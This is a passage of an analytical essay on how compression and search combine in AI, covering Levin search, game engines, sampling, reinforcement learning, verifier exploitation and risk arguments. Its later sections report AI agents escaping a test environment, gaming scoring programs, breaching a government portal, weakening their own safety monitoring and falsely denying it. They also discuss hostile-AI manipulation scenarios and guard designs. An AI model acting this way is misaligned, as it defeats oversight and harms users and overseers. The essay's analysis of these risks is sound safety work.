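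If several answers are correct, their probabilities add up. A thousand or so correct programs of 40 bits each have a combined probability of about 2^−30, which brings the search down to a billion tries.

A better compressor speeds up search only when it shortens the code for the answer, given the problem. A model can save thousands of bits on newspaper articles without making a proof any easier to find. Even two models with the same average code length for the answers can need very different numbers of tries. Suppose one model needs 10 bits for each of two answers, and another needs 0 bits for the first answer and 20 for the second. Both average 10 bits, but the first model needs about 2,000 tries to find both answers, and the second model needs about a million.

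### Levin search

Some candidates take longer to test than others. Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013, written in the 1980s) compares choosing which to test first to betting in a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but bets differ in price and chance of winning. The cheapest way to win is to start with the bet with the highest probability per dollar. A searcher should likewise start with the candidates with the highest probability per second of testing.

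The searcher usually doesn't know how long each test will take. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that works without this information. It sets a total time limit and gives each candidate a share of the time in proportion to its probability. If no candidate succeeds, it doubles the limit and starts again. If a solution has probability p and takes time t to generate and test, the method will find it within a small multiple of t/p. Solomonoff puts that multiple at 2. If p is 1/1,000 and t is 3 seconds, t/p is 50 minutes.

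Solomonoff called t/p the "conceptual jump size" of a problem. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff quotes his account of Levin's more general result, in which the search is over methods for solving the problem. If a method that takes L bits to describe finds the answer in time T, the search will take at most C × T × 2^L, where C allows for the slowness of a general-purpose machine. Because the exponent is the length of the method rather than the answer, a very long answer can be easy to find if a short program produces it.

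In theory, a system with a perfect verifier and unlimited time doesn't need to learn anything. It could prove a theorem by checking every possible proof. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, call systems that work this way "savants". They prove that each bit of information the training data share with the solution can halve the search time, so twenty shared bits can make the search about a million times faster. On this account, a system can solve checkable problems without compression, but the search would take impractically long. Achille and Soatto therefore want to measure intelligence by success per unit of time, not by accuracy alone.

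They also prove that the complexity of whatever generates the data limits how much training can speed up the search, so large gains require a complex source. If a 10-bit program generates all the problems and their solutions, an untrained searcher could find that program in about a thousand tries, so training can't save much more than that.

Solomonoff proposed a system that would alternate between searching and compressing. After solving a problem, it would compress the solution together with the information it already had, which would make similar solutions more probable next time. His example is a machine that learns arithmetic notation from examples such as "35, 41, +: 76". It builds short programs from seven symbols. At first each symbol is equally likely, so the three-symbol program "first number, second number, add" has a probability of 1/343. After a few examples, the machine detects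 that the first two symbols never change, which leaves only four possibilities for the operator. Once it detects that the operator depends on the sign in the question, it has almost nothing left to search for.

Solomonoff admitted that very little of this system existed as a program. *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (2002) describes a later system that reused code from its earlier solutions. It learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks, helped by having first solved simpler tasks involving strings of symbols.

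### Searching a tree of actions

Planning problems require a sequence of actions, and many candidate sequences begin the same way. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted Levin's method to take advantage of this. Their search uses a policy that gives each sequence n a probability π(n). It always extends the sequence with the lowest cost d(n)/π(n), where d(n) is the number of steps. They prove that it reaches a solution n after examining at most

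d(n)/π(n)

sequences.

To prove this, let c be the cost of the solution. Everything the search examines up to the solution has cost at most c, so a branch with probability π has at most cπ steps. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so all the branches together have at most c steps.

Suppose a puzzle takes 20 moves. If the policy gives each correct move a probability of 1/2, the whole solution takes 20 bits and the limit is about 21 million sequences. If it gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the solution takes about 3 bits and the limit is 165.

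Dividing by π(n) would not be enough without the number of steps, because a search that always followed the most probable sequence could continue forever down a path of probability 1/2 and never try a solution of probability 1/4. Orseau and colleagues also give a guarantee for repeated sampling, which works better when many sequences solve the problem. On 1,000 levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, their methods were competitive with a leading planning program.

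*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves that the actual number of search steps can't be far below the guaranteed upper bound, so a developer can train a policy directly to reduce that bound. Because search time grows exponentially with code length, this objective puts much more weight on the hardest problems than ordinary compression does.

### Board games with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, allows an unusually clean comparison of play with and without search. For a given position, its neural network assigns each move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses these predictions to explore possible continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried.

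*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports Elo ratings for the same network with and without search. The network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of the time, and one rated 2,130 points higher would win almost every game. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so it would have compressed any record of Go games equally well.

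The search also trained the network. AlphaGo Zero started with random play and ran 1,600 simulations for every move. Part of its training reduced the code length that the network gave to the moves favoured by the search. The network therefore learned to compress the results of searching, and the next search started from better predictions. By the end, the network without search was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo (Elo 3,144) that had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

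Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, which made it a better compressor of human games. But AlphaGo Zero played better after less than a day of training, because human moves are not always the best ones.

Researchers have since asked how far a network can replace search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million chess games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. It plays by choosing the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The table gives ratings from their tournament between chess programs. These are on a different scale from the Go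 ratings.

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish, with the settings used for training | – | 2,711 |

The transformer also reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have solved them mainly from memory. A network can evidently learn to find in one step much of what an engine finds by searching.

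But Ruoss and colleagues had mostly moved the search from the game to the training, where labelling the data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time. A little search also remained in the game. In winning positions, the transformer gave several moves nearly the same top score and sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the transformer's five best moves all looked certain to win.

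Looking ahead has a further advantage in unfamiliar positions, because it works from the rules of the game. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar model and tested it on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces in the starting position. The model made legal moves from over 96% of these starting positions. It chose Stockfish's top move in only 23% of them, compared with 56% of ordinary positions, partly because many opening moves are about equally good. In full Chess960 games, it was weaker than engines that search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes the original transformer as falling to near amateur level in this variant.

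A network trained on the results of a search can therefore replace the search best when new problems resemble the old ones. Chollet's objection to compressing past experience applies here, and search partly addresses it. Given the rules and enough time, an engine can work out a good move from a position unlike any it has encountered.

### Repeated sampling from language models

The simplest way to search with a language model is to ask it the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

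1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model with a 0.1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt would almost always fail when allowed only one. Over 1,000 independent attempts, though, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which a verifier could then pick out.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. On several tasks, coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew ten-thousandfold, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase.

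If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Coverage rose more slowly than that, so the problems must have varied greatly in difficulty. A problem with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of being solved within 250 attempts, so most of the 44% that remained unsolved must have had much lower chances than that. A coverage curve therefore shows roughly how many bits the model is short of each solution. The 250 attempts make up for about 8 bits, which is too few to solve problems that need 20 or 30.

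### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Instead of sampling many times, a developer can train the model on its own successes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether this gives a language model new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to sample.

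In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

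For example, suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each problem, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add solutions that the base model lacked.

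A recent result from chess is consistent with this. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) took the strongest chess network that plays without search, which had learned by imitating search, and trained it further through self-play. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. When the original network failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time, and the gains came from these near misses. Training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. However, the training lasted only about two thousand steps and was designed to keep the network close to its original preferences.

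Other researchers report that training can go further. In 2025 an Nvidia team found that much longer reinforcement learning produced solutions to some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's help with them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method improved results with both 1 and 256 attempts for models from three families. This only partly answers Yue and colleagues, because the teacher may have supplied the new ideas, much as in distillation.

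AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can create great ability from almost nothing, since it began with random moves. The number of tries needed to find a solution doubles with each bit, which suggests how. Suppose a solution is 40 bits away, so that sampling would take about 10^12 tries. If it consists of four 10-bit steps, and the learner gets a reward after each one, it needs about 1,000 tries per step, or 4,000 in total. Each success changes the model in a way that brings the next step within reach. Without rewards along the way, a model that samples a few hundred answers per problem will rarely produce a success to reinforce unless it could already solve the problem fairly often.

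The dispute is partly about words. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a system that typed at random would eventually produce any proof, so the claim that a base model "already" has an ability only makes sense for a limited number of tries. Training that raises the chance of solving a problem on each try from one in a trillion to one in ten has, for practical purposes, created an ability, while raising it from one in a hundred to nine in ten mainly saves time. Most of what Yue and colleagues observed was closer to the second case.

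### Keeping the best and trying again

A system can also build on partial successes without retraining the model. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does this with programs:

1. A language model sees a few of the best programs found so far and writes a new one.
2. An evaluator runs the new program and scores the result.
3. The system adds good programs to its collection, from which it picks the examples for the next round.

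One of FunSearch's problems was to find as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid, with three values along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. It found a set of 512, up from the previous record of 496. Listing those points directly would take about 6,500 bits, but a short program can generate them. Compression therefore helps this search in two ways. The model gives sensible programs short codes, and the programs are short descriptions of much larger objects.

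AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses stronger language models and edits whole files of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dated from 1969. According to DeepMind, FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. A better model that saves about ten bits per solution would explain this difference, though the two systems differ in other ways too. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaEvolve's results got worse without the evolutionary process, and also with a weaker language model, so both the search and the model contributed.

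The same combination has since spread. The 2026 ARC Prize entry that used a large language model to write and test programs for each puzzle is one example. In mathematics, the verifier is often Lean, a programming language that can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For hard problems, it first generated and trained on many variants, which gave it intermediate steps to learn from. Similar systems have since moved from competition problems to open research questions.

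### Counting the bits that tools save

Code length can also measure what each part of such a system contributes. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) ask how many bits of hints a complete system needs to reproduce a target. The system may include tools, retrieved documents and a verifier as well as a model. They ran each task with and without one component.

| Task | Component added | Bits without it | Bits with it |
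|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed English text | Tool that reverses text | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| Chess games | List of legal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
| Missing parts of a protein | Similar known proteins | 200.65 per sequence | 116.80 per sequence |
| Factual questions | Relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |
| Proteins of a given family | Feedback from a verifier | 402.99 per sequence | 27.58 per sequence |

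Relevant documents saved about 18 bits per answer, which at the exchange rate above would make a search for the exact answer roughly 300,000 times shorter. The list of legal moves makes the search for the next chess move about ten times shorter. Irrelevant documents saved only 3 bits on average, and for 24 of the 100 questions they made the answer harder to find.

Nearly all of the 375 bits that the verifier saved came from reducing failures, so the saving doesn't mean that the search became 2^375 times shorter. Feedback raised the share of proteins that the system could produce within 32 attempts from 68% to 98%. A success takes only 6 bits to encode, but after a failure the researchers had to encode the entire protein, which took more than 1,000 bits.

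Counting bits reveals progress that success rates hide. If a component raises the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10, it seems useless in a system that gets one attempt, because the system almost always fails either way. With a thousand attempts and a verifier, the system will often succeed with the component and almost never without it. Improvements of this kind can accumulate unnoticed until someone adds more search.

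More search also saves bits, but with diminishing returns. In one task, the system summarised a short story and then tried to regenerate a story with the same content. Trying 8 summaries instead of 1 reduced the average code length from 292 bits to 175, and trying 64 reduced it to 128.

Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as small and exploratory. Their method is also limited because the part of the system that writes the hints has access to the target. A real problem-solver doesn't, so it has to use search in place of the hints. The measure also depends on what counts as a successful reproduction. In the story task, the code grew longer as the researchers tightened the standard from requiring the same characters to requiring the same conflict, events and ending.

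### When the verifier is wrong

All these gains depend on the verifier. Suppose a model's answers are correct one time in 1,000, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, the verifier will accept about one correct answer and ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being correct. More sampling produces more accepted answers but doesn't improve that percentage.

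For at least half of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier must accept no more than about one wrong answer in 1,000. If the solution is 20 bits away, the limit is one in a million. The longer the search, the more reliable the verifier has to be. Improving the model shortens the search and reduces how reliable the verifier has to be. If the model were correct one time in ten, the search would be a hundred times shorter, and about 92% of accepted answers would be correct even with the original verifier.

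A verifier that gives scores causes a worse problem, because a search for the highest score also selects for the verifier's largest errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then selected answers that the smaller models rated highly and scored those answers with the large model. As the selection became stricter, the large model's scores first rose and then fell.

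When the search picks the best of n samples, the true score follows the formula

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the imitating model, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. This divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows with the logarithm of the number of tries, just as the number of bits that search can make up for does. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at 1.25 when the search picked the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of a million would bring it down to about 1.02. Larger imitating models, and more data to train them on, made the problem less severe.

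Newer work has found the same effect with other kinds of verifier. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their chess network only on puzzles, which have definite right answers. That version improved more on puzzles than any other they tested, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 Elo points. The verifier was accurate on the puzzles, but solving puzzles was an imperfect substitute for playing well.

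Checking only the final answer can also let unsound reasoning through. Yue and colleagues examined some of the hardest competition problems that their models had solved, and found no sound reasoning for one of six problems with the base model and two of six with the trained one. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve in 2025 also reported that it exploited weaknesses in their scoring programs. For example, if a program tested a condition only at certain points, AlphaEvolve could find a solution that met the condition at those points but violated it elsewhere. The mathematicians had to rewrite the scoring to rule this out.

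Proof checkers come closest to a perfect verifier, which is one reason search has done so well in mathematics. Even there, someone has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Many other goals have no quick and reliable test. An agent that wants to know whether a business plan will work may have to carry it out, which takes months and allows very few tries. For these goals, search has to rely on a learned model of the world in place of a verifier, and it will exploit that model's errors too.

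## Whether a compressor with search is dangerous in practice

Whether a compressor with search is dangerous depends partly on what people connect it to. When a search exploits a weak verifier in mathematics, someone has to spend an afternoon rewriting the scoring program. The same behaviour could do real damage in a system that controls money, software or laboratory equipment.

### What a dangerous system needs

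A capability is dangerous if it lets someone or something cause serious harm that would otherwise have been impossible or too expensive. The harm can come from misuse, where a person chooses a harmful target and the system helps to reach it, or from loss of control, where the system causes harm that nobody chose while pursuing a target. For example, a thief could use a program that is good at finding flaws in bank software to rob a bank. If the bank asked the same program to test its defences, the program could break into a supplier's computers because that was the quickest way to finish the test.

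To do serious harm, a compressor with search needs:

- relevant knowledge in the model, so that a working answer has a short code
- a verifier, or a learned model good enough to stand in for one
- enough computing power for the number of tries
- a way to act, which may be a person who follows its instructions
- a target, which can come from a user, from training or from the verifier.

A compressor supplies only the knowledge, but that knowledge determines how much computing power the search needs, since each bit saved in encoding the answer halves the number of tries. A search that costs $100,000 with one model would cost about $100 million with a model that needed ten more bits to encode the answer. Better compression can therefore make a capability dangerous just by lowering the cost of the search.

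In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a shorter list of requirements for loss of control: intelligence, a way to affect the world and goal-directedness. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most of the risk. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a model trained only to predict text has no goals. But someone can still use it to pursue a goal, by writing the goal into the prompt and doing whatever the model says a person with that goal would do. Misuse is therefore possible even when the system has no goals and no way to affect the world itself.

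### Whether tools stay tools

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI need not be an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. Such a tool can calculate which action would maximise some quantity, as an agent can, but it displays the action for a person to accept or reject instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its users, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

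The writer Gwern quotes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and gives two reasons why tool AIs won't remain tools. One is that people slow them down. If human checks take up half of a trading system's decision time, better software can at most double its speed. People can also become the weak point. In computer-assisted chess, the human players at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 wins increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including misclicks.

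Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

We can infer little from the proof about the systems people actually train because, as Gwern acknowledges, an agent needs enough data to learn when acting helps. Many of Gwern's examples of useful actions also happen inside the computer. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine closely may recognise more objects, but this gives it no power over anything outside the computer. The economic reason has held up better. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, and those companies' models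 now routinely work as agents.

Competition gives people a reason to turn a tool into an agent, even if it doesn't make the tool itself dangerous. The conversion is easy, because someone only has to ask the model what to do next, do it, report the result and ask again, and a short program can automate all of this. *llms as a planning overhang* therefore describes language models as an accelerant for later agents rather than a direct threat. It discusses whether researchers should build agents sooner and better planning tools later, so that the first influential agents have less stored planning ability to draw on. That would be risky, since it would bring forward the agents that pose the threat.

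A tool may even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal will make good use of every available resource, and the tool is one of those resources. Karnofsky could reply that a person would see this recommendation in the plan and could refuse it. That reply holds if people read the plans carefully and the summaries mention what matters. Gwern doubts both, because people check less as they come to trust a tool, and a summary can leave out an important drawback without including anything false.

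Developers may also create agents unintentionally. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 had been trained with reinforcement learning, so its behaviour is evidence about the effect of adding rewards to a predictive model, not about prediction alone.

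### Risks from a model that only predicts

A model with no goals can still produce dangerous output if it accurately predicts something dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) studies how one might safely use a very capable model that only predicts. The user shows the model part of a document, and it predicts the rest by inferring what kind of world would have produced that document. For example, a record of an extraordinarily strong chess game would have pointed to an exceptional human player in 1990, but to a computer by 2022.

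Suppose someone prompts the model with the title page of a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe, dated next year. The model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people finding a solution that soon, and 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a hostile, superhuman AI that would publish a fake solution to manipulate its readers. Given the title page, the AI is about ten times as likely as people to be the author, so the model has a 91% chance of writing what it predicts the hostile AI would write. If the title page had been for a modest advance that people had a 10% chance of making, that chance would have been about 1%.

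The model hasn't made a mistake here, and a better compressor would not necessarily behave more safely. Repeated sampling makes the problem worse, because every extra sample is another chance for the model to imitate the hostile AI. A search that keeps the most impressive answer may also favour these imitations.

Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies. A developer could remove AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI could get people to write for it. A user could set the question in a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, but such an unlikely scenario may itself make manipulation seem the better explanation. Requiring answers to be machine-checkable proofs would help in mathematics, but nobody knows how to put most kinds of useful advice in that form. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that prompting of this kind is safe only for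 work that some conceivable group of people could have done.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose depositors read a model's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast gives a 2% chance of failure, they stay calm and the bank fails 2% of the time. If it gives 99.9%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99.9% of the time. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first has an average code length of 0.14 bits and the second 0.01. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise code length would therefore choose the second and bring down the bank.

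Ordinary training gives a model no practice at influencing the world through its predictions, because they can't affect text that already exists. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such training doesn't teach a model to ignore its influence either, so its behaviour once people start to act on its predictions depends on how it generalises. One partial remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but this doesn't cover the influence of other AI systems that make similar predictions.

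All of this assumes that a language model is a predictor of the world. Hubinger and colleagues consider that plausible, but they also list alternatives, such as the model being a loose collection of rules of thumb. Their evidence from actual models is slight. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, ended an article about the future of AI with a note that an AI writer had written it, but they acknowledge that fine-tuning could have caused this. Despite the risks they list, they think careful prompting of predictive models is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from AI.

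### Could someone manipulate the universal prior?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a stranger worry in a 2016 blog post, which *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* disputes. The universal prior gives some weight to every program, including programs that compute whole universes. Christiano's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some very short programs compute rich worlds, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them.
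2. Some of these beings work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They arrange part of their own world to reproduce the data those people observe. The program that computes their world then predicts well and gains weight.
4. Just before an important decision, they change the output, and the prediction changes with it.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives the Game of Life as an example of a very simple world. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, yet it can produce very complicated patterns.

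The weight of the manipulators' program depends on its length. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares it with an honest program, which has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. The manipulators' program has to specify their universe as well, but it saves bits on the location because they care only about places where someone makes decisions. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose the location takes 200 bits in the honest program, while the manipulators need 150 bits for their universe and 40 for the location. Their program is then 10 bits shorter, so it starts with about a thousand times as much weight.

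Solomonoff's bound on total error is a good reply, because manipulators who keep making false predictions lose their weight in the mixture. But the bound counts an error about tomorrow's rain the same as an error about the safety of a reactor, so a few well-timed errors could do great harm without exceeding the bound.

The practical objections are more convincing. Wyeth notes that the manipulators' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and have an enormous amount of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes. The inhabitants also can't see which part of their world someone is reading as a prediction, so they would struggle to control it. Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously, but still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

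No real compressor searches through programs that compute universes, because those programs would take far too long to run. Below Wyeth's post, one commenter proposes a predictor limited to programs of a certain length and running time, which would keep similar error bounds. Another replies that such bounds don't exclude a program with goals of its own, which could predict correctly for years and then give one false answer when it mattered. This worry applies to real systems, because training a neural network also selects a program by how well it has predicted so far. But it is only a possibility, and the argument gives no reason to think that programs with hidden goals are common among good predictors.

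### Removing one of the ingredients

If a dangerous system needs several ingredients, a developer could try to leave one out. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposed leaving out most of the knowledge. Drexler imagined a time when AI systems that could improve other AI systems already existed, but nobody understood how they worked. Developers would use one of them to build the smallest system that could still learn quickly when taught.

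The smallest learner would contain few facts about the world, because facts take up space and it can learn them later. A vocabulary of 50,000 words at 20 bits each takes a million bits, and nobody could derive it from general principles. The learner would also have no room for detailed plans about the outside world. Developers would teach separate copies one subject each, using material they had checked, and reset each copy after every task so that it could not accumulate other knowledge. One copy might become an excellent aircraft designer without learning anything about politics.

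Drexler's idea is a good use of compression for safety, since a short enough description can't contain secrets. He concedes that it can't guarantee safety, because people could combine safe specialists into a system with almost unlimited abilities. It can also be hard to tell how much a specialist could infer from what it has been taught. Developers have since done nearly the opposite, training most of today's models on one enormous collection of text about almost everything. Narrow knowledge also gives little protection against misuse. One of Drexler's examples of a useful specialist is a superhuman theorem prover, which could help to break codes even if it knew only mathematics.

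Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has knowledge but no goals. One part generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions with probabilities. It favours short theories that fit the data, much as Solomonoff's method does. It should output the one correct probability for each question, which would leave it no freedom to choose an answer for its effect. It also separates whether a sentence is true from whether somebody wrote it, so that it can predict what liars say without presenting it as true.

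One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guard for other AI systems. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and a proposed action has no chance of causing harm under one theory and a 40% chance under the other. A predictor that relied on a single theory might estimate no risk. The Scientist AI would average over both theories and output 20%, and a guard set to block anything above 1% would stop the action.

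The system Bengio and colleagues propose is close to a pure compressor with no target. They accept that people could still misuse it, for example by asking it to design a weapon, and that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and carrying out the answers. They would use the system as its own guard, screening the questions it receives and the answers it gives, and they also call for laws and treaties. The guard would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. As with any imperfect verifier, an agent that searches through millions of plans will tend to find ones that the guard wrongly approves.

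Also, nobody has built a Scientist AI at the scale of today's leading models. Researchers have tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, and a system can't give weight to a theory it never finds. Gwern's economic argument applies too, since a company that could have an agent may not want to settle for a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers may build agents despite the risks, so they designed the Scientist AI to also work as a guard against unsafe agents.

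### What has happened so far

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The weakness effectively halved the strength of its keys, and finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were at risk.

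A hostile user could have run the same search on the same target and kept the result secret. The case is therefore good evidence of a capability that would be dangerous in hostile hands and that many criminal groups and most governments could afford. It is not evidence of loss of control, because a person chose the target and published the answer.

Ordinary software shows what happens when many people have such a capability. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the year's count of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, but at that same share, doubling the number of flaws also doubles the number of exploited flaws to defend against.

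Defenders use the same tools, but repairing flaws now takes them longer than finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes VulnCheck's examination of Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people responsible for the software, so about 4% were marked as fixed. A search can find a flaw in hours, but someone still has to write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and get users to install it.

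Models can also work alone for longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour on METR's mostly software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the figure had been doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 50% success rate is too low for most employers, but it can be enough for an attacker, who can try again after a failure as long as nobody notices.

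OpenAI's incidents are closer to loss of control. By mid-October 2026 the company had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). OpenAI then described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, and one of the agents later falsely denied it. The company said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

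We can't estimate how often agents misbehave from nineteen cases, because we don't know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble or how many incidents went unnoticed. But the cases show that an agent can cause harm nobody asked for while working on an ordinary task outside a laboratory.

### Where checking is slow

Search suits code-breaking and software because a computer can test many candidates quickly and cheaply. A search that needs about 1,000 tries takes 17 minutes at one test per second. If each test is a two-week laboratory experiment, the same search takes 38 years when the experiments run one after another, and finishing much sooner would require running hundreds at once. A better model could shorten the search, but physical tests also require materials, equipment and practical skill.

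*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. About 5% of the language-model group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the tasks were pooled, the models were estimated to make success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 2.6.

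Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished the sequence, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and METR's figures suggest that models have improved greatly since then, at least at software. The result is still a reason not to judge physical danger from written tests, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work correctly without being able to teach someone the skill of doing it.

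### What would isolate compression and search

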